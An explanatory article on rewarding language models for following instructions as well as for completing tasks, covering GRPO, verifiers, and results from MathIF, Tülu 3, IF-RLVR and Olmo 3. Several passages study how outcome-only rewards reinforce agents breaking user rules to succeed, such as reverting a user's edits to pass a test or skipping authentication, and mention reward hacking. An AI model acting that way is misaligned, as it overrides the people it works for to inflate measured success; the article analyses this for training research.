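# Rewarding Language Models for Following Instructions as Well as for Completing Tasks

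## What are the two rewards, and how does training use them?

A large language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. In pre-training, developers train it on a very large collection of documents, most of them from the web. A model fresh from pre-training can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such model continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with a senator from Arizona, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Post-training, the training that follows, shapes how the model answers and acts.

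Lambert divides post-training into three methods. In instruction fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference fine-tuning, developers adjust the model toward answers people prefer, often using a second model trained to predict those preferences. In the newest method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's work and developers use the results to train it.

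### Rollouts, rewards and verifiers

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a prompt, and each complete attempt, called a rollout, receives a numerical score, called a reward. A rollout can be a single answer to a chat question or, for an agent (a model that takes actions such as running commands or placing phone calls), every action it takes during the attempt. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters to make high-scoring rollouts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The algorithm has no other information about what the developers wanted, so training does not select for anything the reward leaves out and may select against it.

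In RLVR, the reward comes from a verifier, a program that checks whether a rollout meets a stated condition. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*, a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their verifier gives a correct response a fixed reward (10 points in their runs) and any other response zero. For a maths problem, it extracts the final number from the response and compares it with the known answer. For code, a verifier usually runs unit tests, which call the new code with known inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. Some developers give partial credit based on the share of tests that pass.

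A verifier can score instructions in the same way. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025), a report on a mid-sized reasoning model, gives an example in which the user asks for tips on managing stress, with at least three bullet points and fewer than 100 words. The developers store a label and settings for each instruction with the prompt, in this case three bullets and a limit of 100 words. The verifier returns true or false for each instruction, and the reward is 1 only if all are true. A response with four bullets and 140 words therefore earns 0, the same as a response that ignores both requests.

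The checks in that example come from IFEval, a benchmark by Google researchers for measuring how well models follow instructions. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 types of instruction that a simple, deterministic program can check, such as a word count, a required keyword or a ban on commas. If the user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks can make a strict text match fail. The paper therefore adds a looser score, which also tests versions of the response without bold or italic marks, without its first line or without its last. The looser score can pass a response that breaks the instruction, since deleting a line can bring an overlong answer under its word limit. *AM-Thinking-v1* uses the strict score for its rewards.

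### Two rewards, and several kinds of instruction

When a user asks a coding agent to fix a failing test and adds, "do not revert my edits", a task-success reward scores each rollout on whether the test passes, regardless of how the agent made it pass. An adherence reward gives credit for following an explicit instruction, or deducts points for breaking one, whether or not the task succeeds. In this example, it depends on whether the agent left the user's edits alone.

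Some instructions are easier to build an adherence reward for than others. "Use at most 100 words" is a checkable constraint, because a program can determine whether the response complies. "Write with a funny tone", which Zhou and colleagues give as an example of an instruction with no clear standard, is a judged constraint, because a person or another model has to read the response, and two readers may disagree.

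A verifier can check an output constraint, such as "Return the answer as JSON" (a structured data format), from the final text alone. It needs the record of the agent's actions to check a path constraint, such as "Do not phone the customer outside business hours", because a resolved billing dispute looks the same whether the agent called at noon or at midnight.

The last distinction is whether following a constraint makes the model worse at the task. A user who wants the capital of France in lower-case letters has set a neutral constraint, because the model can comply without losing accuracy. A user who wants a hard maths problem solved in at most 50 words, working included, has probably set one that lowers accuracy, because the limit leaves no room for long working. Lambert reports that heavy reinforcement learning tends to make models write longer responses, and that the extra length goes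 along with better results.

The same constraint can be neutral in one task and costly in another, and the literature sometimes blurs the distinction. In *RLVP*, a paper on training agents that deal with real people, Li and Shi (2026) call rules such as business hours and required authentication "outcome-neutral" because following them does not determine whether the agent solves the task. But they also write that breaking such rules often raises the apparent success rate, because shortcuts speed things up. Rules like that are costly in the sense used here. For example, an authentication step is neutral as long as every customer remembers the password, but it becomes costly when a customer has forgotten it and skipping the step would close the ticket.

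### How GRPO turns rewards into training

A reward of 1 provides hardly any information when the model already solves the problem nine times in ten, but a success on a problem it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. Training algorithms therefore compare each reward with a baseline. In PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older algorithm, the baseline comes from an additional model, typically about as large as the one being trained, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need the additional model. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same prompt (64 per question in the DeepSeekMath runs), scores each one and uses the group's average score as the baseline.

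The result of the comparison is the rollout's advantage. For rollout *i* with reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, the formula is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over all the rewards in the group. Every piece of text in a rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage makes the whole rollout more likely next time and a negative one makes it less likely. Two further terms restrain the update. One limits how far a single batch can move the model, and the other penalizes drift from a reference copy.

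Developers disagree about whether to divide by the standard deviation. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that when answers are scored only as right or wrong, the advantage of a correct rollout equals the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct rollouts. In a group of eight, a single correct answer gets an advantage of about 2.65, while each of seven correct answers gets about 0.38. The paper warns that a lone success may be a lucky guess, which the formula would still amplify. In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed keeping the subtraction but dropping the division, which gives 0.875 and 0.125 in the same two cases. Lambert sees a drawback to this too, because the model may have the most to learn from a prompt on which only one rollout succeeds.

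A group in which every rollout has the same reward produces no training signal, with or without the division, because each reward equals the mean and the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the full formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to set every advantage in the group to zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds that the signal is missing however many of the rollouts were wrong. It is also missing when all of them were right. For example, if every rollout in a group fixes the failing test but half of them revert the user's edits to do it, a task-success reward alone produces no correction.

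An adherence reward can supply the missing contrast. Li and Shi express this through the variance of the rewards in a group, meaning the square of their standard deviation. If the total reward *R* is the outcome *O* plus a weight β times a second signal Φ, then

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

The covariance in the last term is positive when the two signals tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. If every rollout in a group succeeds, or every rollout fails, all terms except the middle one are zero, and anything the model learns from that group comes from the second signal.

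### Four rollouts on one prompt

To see what a model learns from each reward, suppose there are four rollouts on a single prompt, one for each combination of solving or failing the task and keeping or breaking the constraint. The first scheme gives a reward of 1 for solving the task and 0 otherwise. The second adds 0.5 whenever a rollout keeps the constraint. The advantages below are the rewards minus the group mean, without the division.

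| Rollout | Task solved | Constraint kept | Task-only reward | Advantage | Task + 0.5 × adherence | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 1 | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.25 |
| B | yes | yes | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 | +0.75 |
| C | no | yes | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| D | no | no | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.75 |

When task success is the only reward, training reinforces A and B equally, although A broke the user's instruction. It discourages C and D equally, although C followed the instruction. Following the instruction therefore has no effect on the update, and any habit of following or breaking instructions that happens to accompany success also gets stronger.

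The summed reward separates A from B and C from D. Training now pushes B's probability up three times as strongly as A's, and D's down three times as strongly as C's. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales these numbers (to about +0.45 for A, +1.34 for B, −0.45 for C and −1.34 for D) without changing their order. But A's value is still positive, so in this group, a rollout that solves the task by breaking the instruction becomes more likely, though by less than before.

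Whether A's advantage is positive depends on the other rollouts in its group. In a group with three rollouts like B, A's reward of 1 is below the mean of 1.375, so its advantage is −0.375. *GDEPO* (2026) proves a general version of this: when developers add other rewards to correctness, a correct rollout can end up with a negative advantage. This looks like a fault in pure maths training, but it is close to the purpose of an adherence reward, since it lets training discourage successes that the user did not authorize. The size of the adherence bonus also matters. If it had exceeded 1 in the original group of four, A's advantage would have been negative and C's positive, and training would have favoured following instructions but failing the task over succeeding by forbidden means. How large the bonus should be, and whether a gate or a penalty would work better than a sum, are separate design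 questions.

So far the constraint has been neutral, in that half of the rollouts that kept it also solved the task. But it can also conflict with the task, for example when the quickest way to make the failing test pass is to revert the user's edits. If three rollouts do so and succeed, and the fourth leaves the edits alone and fails, the task-only rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with advantages of +0.25 for each of the three and −0.75 for the fourth. Adding the bonus of 0.5 raises the fourth reward to 0.5 and halves the advantages to +0.125 and −0.375, so training still makes reverting the edits more likely and leaving them alone less likely. In Li and Shi's formula the covariance is now negative, so the two rewards partly cancel.

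Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the halving, because when a group contains only two different rewards, the advantages don't depend on the size of the gap between them. They come to about +0.58 and −1.73 with or without the bonus, so at this weight the second reward has no effect in this group. The algorithm also can't reinforce the behaviour the user wanted, a fix that preserves the edits, because no rollout in the group produced one.

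Outcome pressure is the push, created by rewarding task success, toward whatever raises the measured result, including forbidden shortcuts. Does an adherence reward counteract this pressure, so that the trained model follows an instruction even when breaking it would earn more reward, or does it teach only the kinds of constraint that a verifier checked?

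## What happens to instruction-following when only task success is rewarded?

Instruction-following tends to get worse when models are rewarded only for task success. The most direct evidence comes from *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), which measured how well several models followed instructions before and after training on maths problems.

### Training for correct maths answers

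Their benchmark, MathIF, contains 420 maths problems, from primary-school word problems to competition questions, each with one, two or three constraints attached. A Python program can check all 15 kinds of constraint, which include a word limit, a ban on commas, answering entirely in another language and ending with a fixed phrase. The main measure, hard accuracy, is the share of prompts on which the response meets every constraint. Soft accuracy gives partial credit, so a response that meets two constraints out of three scores two thirds.

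Fu and colleagues trained four Qwen2.5 base models with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The table gives their hard accuracy on MathIF and their average score on five ordinary maths benchmarks.

| Model | Constraints kept, before | Constraints kept, after | Maths score, before | Maths score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00% | 9.52% | 1.21% | 14.58% |
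| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95% | 10.48% | 13.59% | 28.39% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28% | 8.33% | 18.91% | 24.88% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76% | 7.85% | 20.68% | 32.61% |

These runs are controlled, since each model differs from its earlier version only in the training, but most of the drops are small. Out of 420 prompts, Qwen2.5-1.5B met all the constraints on two fewer after training, and the two maths models did so on four and eight fewer. Chance alone could easily produce differences of that size. Qwen2.5-7B's drop of 23 prompts is harder to attribute to chance. Soft accuracy also fell for all four models, by between 0.9 and 5.9 points, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size. Scores also had little room to fall, because even the best model met all the constraints on fewer than one in six prompts before training.

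The reward may not be the only cause of the decline in instruction-following. In separate runs, Fu and colleagues trained the same models to imitate long reasoning written by a stronger model, without reinforcement learning. Hard accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B fell to 7.86%, lower than after reinforcement learning. Adding reinforcement learning after the imitation training made the model fail only one more prompt.

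Length is one possible cause common to both methods. Fu and colleagues continued reinforcement learning on a small reasoning model with different caps on rollout length, and gave no reward to rollouts that exceeded the cap. With a cap of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), hard accuracy rose from 17.14% to 19.05%, while the maths score fell from 36.13% to 28.73%. With a cap of about 8,000, hard accuracy fell to 14.29% and the maths score rose to 39.82%. Both runs rewarded only correctness, but instruction-following improved when the model had less room to reason and worsened when it had more.

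Their explanation is that long reasoning separates the instruction from the answer, and the model loses track of the instruction. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the reasoning. Hard accuracy for Qwen3-32B, a larger model, rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, which suggests that many of its failures came from neglecting the constraint rather than being unable to follow it. But its correctness on the same prompts fell from 70.00% to 63.81%.

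Fu and colleagues also tested 23 finished reasoning models, and the best, Qwen3-14B, satisfied every constraint on only 50.71% of prompts. Comparisons between finished models are weaker evidence about the effect of rewards. For example, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.38% on IFEval and a reasoning model built from it scored 78.74%, but its developers trained it by imitation, without a reasoning reward.

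### Instructions about the reasoning itself

A verifier for maths normally checks only the final answer, so it puts even less pressure on the reasoning before it. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models follow instructions about that reasoning. They paired 300 questions in maths, science and common sense with six kinds of instruction: reason in a given language, stay under a word limit, end with a set disclaimer, use JSON, write only in capitals, and avoid commas. They gave six open models the same instructions twice, once for the reasoning and once for the answer.

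On average, the models followed instructions in 15.6% of their reasoning traces and 57.3% of their answers. The best model, Qwen3-235B, did so in about 25% of its reasoning traces and 78.7% of its answers. Compliance varied widely between instructions. DeepSeek-R1 always reasoned in the requested language, but none of the six models ever reasoned in JSON or entirely in capitals.

Compliance also fell as the questions got harder. For each model, Kwon and colleagues compared accuracy on the five question sources with compliance in the reasoning, and found an average correlation of 0.784. The correlation stayed positive after they controlled for the length of the reasoning, so length can't fully explain it. But each correlation rests on only five sources, which differ in subject as well as difficulty.

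Kwon and colleagues suggest that large-scale training with verifiable rewards may be responsible, because it places little weight on the reasoning. They did not run that training, and they have no scores for the same models before it, so their results show that the models ignore instructions about their reasoning but not that the reward caused this. The models may never have learned to follow such instructions.

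### Is there a trade-off?

*Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant model, scored 73.9 on IFEval (using the looser score) and averaged 32.8 on six tests of reasoning and knowledge. A reasoning model of the same size, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, scored 61.7 on IFEval and averaged 52.0 on the six tests. This again compares finished models with different training histories.

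Their own training runs are more informative. They trained the reasoning model further with GRPO on a mixture of prompts, rewarding it for correct answers to maths and science questions and for keeping the constraints in other requests, which had up to five each. Its IFEval score rose from 61.7 to 71.7, while its average on the reasoning tests stayed at 52.0. Within that average, its scores on two sets of competition maths problems fell by 1.3 and 2.7 points, and its score on a logic test rose by 2.4.

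So a model can learn to follow instructions again without reasoning worse overall, at least when developers reward the two on separate prompts. Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when developers reward both on the same prompt and following the constraint makes the answer worse.

### The Policy Cliff argument

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, offers a mathematical explanation for the decline and cites the four before-and-after comparisons by Fu and colleagues as support. A policy here means a model's rule for choosing the next piece of text. The argument begins with the difference between the reward developers use and the reward that would capture everything they want:

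$$R_{\text{true}} = R_{\text{train}} + R_{\text{missing}}$$

For a maths model, *R*<sub>train</sub> scores the final answer, and *R*<sub>missing</sub> would score things like format, length and language. Xu proves that a policy that is optimal for *R*<sub>train</sub> is suboptimal for the full reward if the model sometimes reaches a point where some choice is among the best available under *R*<sub>train</sub> and does better on *R*<sub>missing</sub> than the policy does on average.

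A right-or-wrong reward often gives different policies the same score. A correct answer in JSON scores the same as that answer in prose, and a correct short solution scores the same as a correct long one. Which policy the model learns may then depend on random noise in training, or on the penalty for drifting from a reference copy. Xu points out that this penalty favours whichever of the tied policies is closest to the starting model.

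A very small additional reward can break the tie. Xu proves that for any positive number ε, there is a reward that differs from the original by at most ε and makes the preferred choice strictly better than its rival. The model's best policy can then switch abruptly even though the value of each choice has hardly changed, which is the "cliff" of the title. The proposed remedy is to add an instruction reward to the correctness reward, so that training selects policies that do well on both.

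This works for neutral constraints, because the policies that keep them and the policies that break them really are tied. Costly constraints are different. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability *p*<sub>keep</sub> when it keeps the constraint and *p*<sub>break</sub> when it breaks it, and suppose that keeping it earns a bonus *b* on top of a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Keeping the constraint pays better on average only if

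$$b > p_{\text{break}} - p_{\text{keep}}$$

If the chance of success is 0.9 whether or not the model follows the constraint, a bonus of 0.001 is enough to make following it the best policy. If the constraint is a 50-word limit that lowers the chance of success to 0.6, the bonus has to exceed 0.3. With a bonus of 0.1, the best policy is still to ignore the limit. Xu's theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that the two choices are equally good to begin with. The tie-breaker does not help either, because no policy has both the highest accuracy and full compliance.

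The second reward in Xu's main example of a successful tie-breaker seems too large to act only as a tie-breaker. In 2025, Aggarwal and Welleck trained a model to reason at a length given in the prompt, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for every token of deviation from the target. A response that misses the target by 1,000 tokens therefore loses 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for a correct answer. The model learned to control its length and beat a baseline that enforced a token limit. This is evidence that a sufficiently large second reward can work, but not that a tiny one would.

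MathIF suggests that many ordinary constraints make it harder for current models to answer correctly. Adding constraints to the prompt lowered correctness for 21 of the 23 models that Fu and colleagues tested. Some lost only two or three points, but one small reasoning model fell from 59.76% to 36.43%. This is only a rough measure of how much following constraints lowers correctness, because a constraint may distract a model that then breaks it anyway.

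Ties also can't explain why instruction-following fell. If following instructions doesn't affect the reward, training might just as well strengthen the habit in some models and weaken it in others, and a penalty for drift would tend to preserve it. But hard and soft accuracy fell in all four models. Something must have pushed them down, such as longer reasoning or forgetting a skill that training never used. Xu suggests forgetting, arguing that the model devotes its capacity to the rewarded objective while the unrewarded skill degrades. However, the theorems describe the best possible policies, and Xu acknowledges that they don't capture the training process. The theorems also don't cover choices that never come up. If the training problems are plain maths questions, the model never has to choose between keeping a constraint and breaking one, so adding an instruction reward would do nothing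 until developers also added prompts with constraints.

The argument fits better when the rules apply during training, as they did in Li and Shi's agent experiments. In those experiments, models trained only on outcomes solved their tasks, but in nearly every episode they broke rules that did not affect the outcome.

### Do newer models still show the decline?

All of the models in MathIF date from spring 2025 or earlier, and reports from 2026 give only indirect evidence about their successors. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which combines the parameters of a reasoning model with those of a model that follows instructions well, still assumes that reasoning models are in tension with strict instruction-following. But its examples, OpenAI's o1 series and DeepSeek-R1, belong to the earlier generation.

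*Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It describes training coding agents to obey a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request, which may restrict the agent's tools or fix its output format. The developers report that without explicit supervision for instruction-following, reinforcement learning tends to make the model forget these behaviours. Over half of their agentic coding tasks earned no reward because the model broke a rule in the system prompt before any of its code was evaluated. This is the developers' account of their own training, and it concerns long tasks in which an agent has many chances to break a rule.

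Other developers now train for instruction-following separately. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a stage of reinforcement learning on instructions follows a stage on coding. After the added stage, five of the six scores were higher, one of them rising from 31.1 to 55.8, and the sixth fell from 87.6 to 86.4. This is a controlled test of the added stage, but it doesn't show whether the coding stage had lowered the scores, because the comparison starts from the model that had already finished coding training.

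*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) puts the instruction stage first. Its model scored 83.13% on IFBench, a benchmark of checkable constraints that IFEval does not contain, and a later stage based on human preferences had a negligible effect on instruction-following. So further reinforcement learning doesn't always erode the skill. A preference reward, unlike a correctness reward, may protect it, since people tend to prefer answers that do what they asked.

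Models still have difficulty following instructions about their reasoning, and GRPO may be part of the reason. It scores each rollout as a whole, so a sentence that breaks the instruction gets the same credit as the sentences that follow it. *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits* (2026) describes an alternative in which a program or another model finds the first violation in the reasoning and supplies the text that should have appeared there, and the model being trained learns from that correction. In the paper's comparisons, this improved compliance more than GRPO did, and the model largely kept its skills on other tasks.

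## How do open training recipes reward checkable constraints?

Developers who publish their training recipes usually reward correct answers and following constraints in the same stage of training, but on different prompts. A maths problem has a verifier that checks the answer, and a request for a poem without commas has one that checks for commas. This trains both skills, but few of the prompts would give the model a higher reward for breaking a constraint.

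### Tülu 3: half maths, half constraints

The pattern goes back to Tülu 3, released in November 2024. Lambert and colleagues trained the models with instruction fine-tuning, then preference fine-tuning, then RLVR. The preference stage used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

Most of the models' instruction-following came from the two earlier stages. On IFEval, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8 after instruction fine-tuning, 81.1 after DPO and 82.4 after RLVR. The instruction fine-tuning data included 29,980 requests with checkable instructions, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in the roles of many invented people. When Lambert and colleagues left out everything written in this way, including maths and code problems, the score after instruction fine-tuning was only 53.6.

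For the RLVR stage they combined three sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Number | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, primary-school word problems | 7,473 | The final number matches the known answer |
| MATH, competition problems | 7,500 | The final answer matches the known answer |
| Ordinary requests with constraints added | 14,973 | The response keeps the constraint |

Constraint prompts make up exactly half of the data. The developers created them by adding constraints of IFEval's 25 types to requests from an older training set.

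A kept constraint earns the same 10 points as a correct answer, and a response that runs on without finishing loses 10. Both rewards train the same model, but no single prompt rewards both correctness and constraint-following. The maths verifiers don't check format, and when a prompt asks for a poem without commas, a dull poem that has none earns as much as a good one.

Lambert and colleagues used PPO, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. They first trained a separate model on each set of prompts. Each run improved the benchmark it targeted, but the average over all benchmarks did not always rise, and it typically fell as the model drifted further. Adding scores from a model of human preferences to the correctness reward on GSM8K made the results noisier, so the final runs used only the verifiers.

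RLVR raised the 70B model's IFEval score from 82.6 to 83.2 and its MATH score from 62.3 to 63.0, while GSM8K stayed at 93.5. The 8B model's gains were larger, but the developers chose which version of it to keep based on its MATH and IFEval scores, which probably inflated both.

For the largest model, at 405B, they dropped the constraint prompts, which had helped little in early runs, and GSM8K, on which the model had little left to gain. After 75 training steps on MATH, the model's MATH score had risen from 59.9 to 67.3 and its IFEval score from 85.0 to 86.0. Training for correct answers alone did not lower instruction-following, unlike in the experiments by Fu and colleagues, but the run was very short and a one-point rise may be noise.

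### Adding several constraints to one request

The constraint prompts in Tülu 3 achieved little, but this reflected the recipe more than the approach of rewarding checkable constraints. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained models on constraints alone, a method they call IF-RLVR, and obtained much larger gains.

Each prompt combines a request drawn at random from Tülu 3's instruction fine-tuning data with at least one constraint, up to a maximum that varied from one to six. The constraints come from the 25 IFEval types and 29 new ones, which include counting, formatting and copying parts of the prompt. A dictionary of conflicts prevents combinations that no response could satisfy, such as a minimum of 300 words with a maximum of 100. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. Training used GRPO with 16 rollouts per prompt, and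 2,000 steps took about a day on eight processors.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave higher scores than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts contain at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two.

About a third of the requests in the Tülu 3 data are maths problems, so a random sample will include many of them. IF-RLVR could have checked both the answer and the constraints on those prompts, but it rewards only meeting the constraints, so a wrong solution in the requested format gets the same reward as a right one.

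The reward for a prompt with *n* constraints is a weighted sum:

$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, m_i\, w_i$$

Here *v<sub>i</sub>* is the verifier's result for constraint *i*, *m<sub>i</sub>* is a multiplier and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a weight. Only the product of *m<sub>i</sub>* and *w<sub>i</sub>* matters, and developers can use it to make some constraints count for more than others.

### Scoring a prompt with three constraints

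Suppose the request is "Describe Lisbon for a travel brochure", and the program appends three constraints: use at most 60 words, use the word "harbour" at least twice, and do not use commas. The table compares three ways to score four possible responses. In the weighted sum, the word limit has a weight of 2 and each of the other constraints has a weight of 1.

| Response | At most 60 words | "Harbour" twice | No commas | Share kept | Weighted sum | All or nothing |
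|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| B | yes | yes | no | 0.67 | 3 | 0 |
| C | no | yes | yes | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| D | no | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the reward is the share of constraints kept, B and C get the same reward although they broke different constraints. The group average is 0.58, so both have an advantage of +0.08, and training reinforces both even though each broke a constraint. The weighted sum separates them, with advantages of +0.75 for B and −0.25 for C, but only because someone chose to weight the word limit twice as heavily as the comma ban. All-or-nothing scoring, the rule in *AM-Thinking-v1*, reinforces only A and gives C and D the same reward.

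All-or-nothing scoring has a bigger problem when no response is perfect. If the model had produced a second response like D instead of A, every reward would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the group. Scoring by the share of constraints kept would still favour B and C, each with an advantage of +0.33, over the two failures.

Groups like this are common. Pyatkin and colleagues tested five existing models on prompts with up to five constraints. The share of responses that met every constraint ranged from 6% for Llama 3 8B to 26% for a 72B Qwen model. If a model succeeded 6% of the time on every prompt, about 37% of groups of 16 responses would contain no success. The real figure would be higher, because the models mostly succeeded on the same easy prompts. Of the prompts they got completely right, 54% had a single constraint and only 2% had five.

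With the weighted sum, the maximum reward depends on the number of constraints. If every constraint counts for 1, it is 6 for a prompt with six constraints and 1 for a prompt with one. Prompts with many constraints therefore tend to change the model more. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes this difference in scale.

### Replaying failures as successes

*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hindsight instruction Replay, which keeps the all-or-nothing reward but still learns from imperfect responses. It adapts an idea from older reinforcement learning, in which an agent that fails to reach its goal can still learn how to reach the place where it ended up.

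For each prompt, the method samples six responses and gives a reward of 1 to those that satisfy every constraint. It then selects two of the failed responses, makes a copy of the prompt for each without the constraints that response broke, and gives the response a reward of 1 for the shortened prompt. The model trains on both the original and the rewritten prompt-response pairs. In the Lisbon example, response B earns 0 for the original prompt and 1 for a version without the comma ban. The prompts differ only in that ban, so the two rewards together, unlike a score of 0.67, show which constraint the response broke.

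Zhang and colleagues score failed responses to decide which ones to replay. The score is the response's entropy, which measures how uncertain the model was about its choice of words, plus the share of constraints it met times a weight that grows during training. The selection therefore gives more room to varied responses early on and later favours responses that met nearly all the constraints.

The rewriting step has a loophole. Response D broke all three constraints, so its rewritten prompt would only ask for a description of Lisbon, and D would earn the full reward however bad the description was. Giving more weight to the share of constraints kept makes a choice like D less likely, especially later in training.

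Zhang and colleagues compared the three methods on 16,000 prompts with more than five constraints each. Programs checked some of the constraints, and another language model checked the others. The table gives the share of benchmark prompts on which each model met every constraint.

| Model | Benchmark | Before | All or nothing | Share kept | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | IFEval | 71.2 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 83.6 |
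| Llama-3.2-3B | IFBench | 23.8 | 25.3 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 72.6 | 76.2 | 77.3 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFBench | 26.2 | 31.1 | 31.6 | 35.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFEval | 83.4 | 85.0 | 85.8 | 86.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | IFBench | 29.9 | 34.1 | 36.9 | 40.5 |

The experiments covered three models on seven benchmarks each. Rewarding the share of constraints kept beat all-or-nothing scoring in 17 of the 21 comparisons, but only one of the gaps was larger than two points, so the choice between them seems to matter little. Replay beat both in all 21. On IFBench, replaying randomly chosen failures produced about half of replay's advantage over the share-based reward, so the rule for selecting failures matters as well as the rewriting.

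These models trained only on instructions, yet on a set of 500 competition maths problems, one model's score did not change and the other two gained 1.2 and 1.4 points.

### Mixed training against constraint-only training

Tülu 3's mixed stage and IF-RLVR started from the same DPO-trained 8B model, so their results may seem comparable.

| 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 84.3 |
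| Mixed maths and constraints (Tülu 3) | 82.4 | 28.9 | 87.6 |
| Constraints only (IF-RLVR) | 92.2 | 44.6 | 83.2 |

The introduction to Pyatkin and colleagues' paper gives the model's IFBench score after constraint-only training as 45.9. The results tables give 44.6 for this model and 45.9 for a different one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the figure in the introduction is probably a mistake.

Constraint-only training gained 11.1 points on IFEval, against 1.3 for the mixture, but lost 1.1 on GSM8K, where the mixture gained 3.3. It also lowered the model's score on a test of general chat answers from 33.5 to 21.3. The two recipes differ in much more than the maths prompts, so these results don't show that mixing in maths prevents most of the potential gain in instruction-following. IF-RLVR used GRPO instead of PPO, at least four times as many constraint prompts and more than twice as many types of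 constraint, and it put several constraints on one prompt. Any of these could account for much of the difference.

Pyatkin and colleagues isolated the effect of the training method by training the 8B model with either GRPO or DPO, using the same prompts and verifiers. Each DPO pair contained one response that kept every constraint and one that did not. GRPO scored 89.65 on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67, but their IFBench scores were much closer, at 30.6 and 29.3. GRPO's 30.6 is well below the 44.6 in the table above, although both runs started from the same model. This experiment used the strict score, which may explain part of the gap, but the size of the IFBench gain depends on details of the set-up.

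*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's next recipe, tests mixing more closely by training the same 7B reasoning model on constraint prompts alone and on a mixture that also included maths, code and general chat. Both runs reached similar IFEval scores. General chat scores fell as IFEval rose in the constraint-only run, but stayed high in the mixed run. The paper attributes this to the chat prompts, on which another language model scored the quality of each answer.

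The mixed run earned less reward on the constraint prompts during training than the constraint-only run, but it did about as well on the benchmark. The developers suggest that mixing may reduce reward hacking, since the constraint-only run's extra reward did not improve instruction-following on new prompts.

### Recipes since Tülu 3

*Olmo 3* has two versions of each model. Think writes out long reasoning before it answers, and Instruct answers directly. Their reinforcement learning data has these proportions:

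| Prompts | Reward | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests with constraints | 1 if the response keeps all of them | 30,186 (29%) | 38,000 (22%) |
| Maths | 1 if the answer is correct | 30,186 (29%) | 64,000 (37%) |
| Code | Based on the tests passed | 23,110 (22%) | 20,000 (12%) |
| General chat | 0 to 1, from a judge model | 21,387 (20%) | 49,950 (29%) |

As in Tülu 3, each prompt has one kind of reward. The developers chose the Think proportions by training briefly on one dataset at a time and watching benchmark results. They aimed for roughly equal amounts of each kind, with slightly more maths and constraints because those had seemed the most effective.

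*Olmo 3* takes its constraint prompts from IF-RLVR, with up to five constraints each, but scores them all or nothing instead of using a weighted sum. This puts every domain on the same scale, since a prompt with five constraints can give no more reward than a maths problem. It also brings back the problem of groups with no successful response. *Olmo 3* therefore discards every group in which all the rewards are equal and samples more prompts until the batch is full. For the 7B Think model, it also removes prompts that were too easy, which the model had solved in more than five of eight trial attempts.

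Reinforcement learning raised the 7B Think model from 75.9 to 88.2 on IFEval and from 28.3 to 41.6 on IFBench. So a mixed recipe can produce large gains in instruction-following even when only 29% of the prompts contain constraints, compared with half in Tülu 3. The 7B Instruct model improved much less, from 82.0 to 85.8 and from 29.3 to 32.3. A better starting point can't explain its smaller gain on IFBench, because the two models began within a point of each other. Reasoning before answering may help a model keep constraints, but the two models also trained on different mixtures, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

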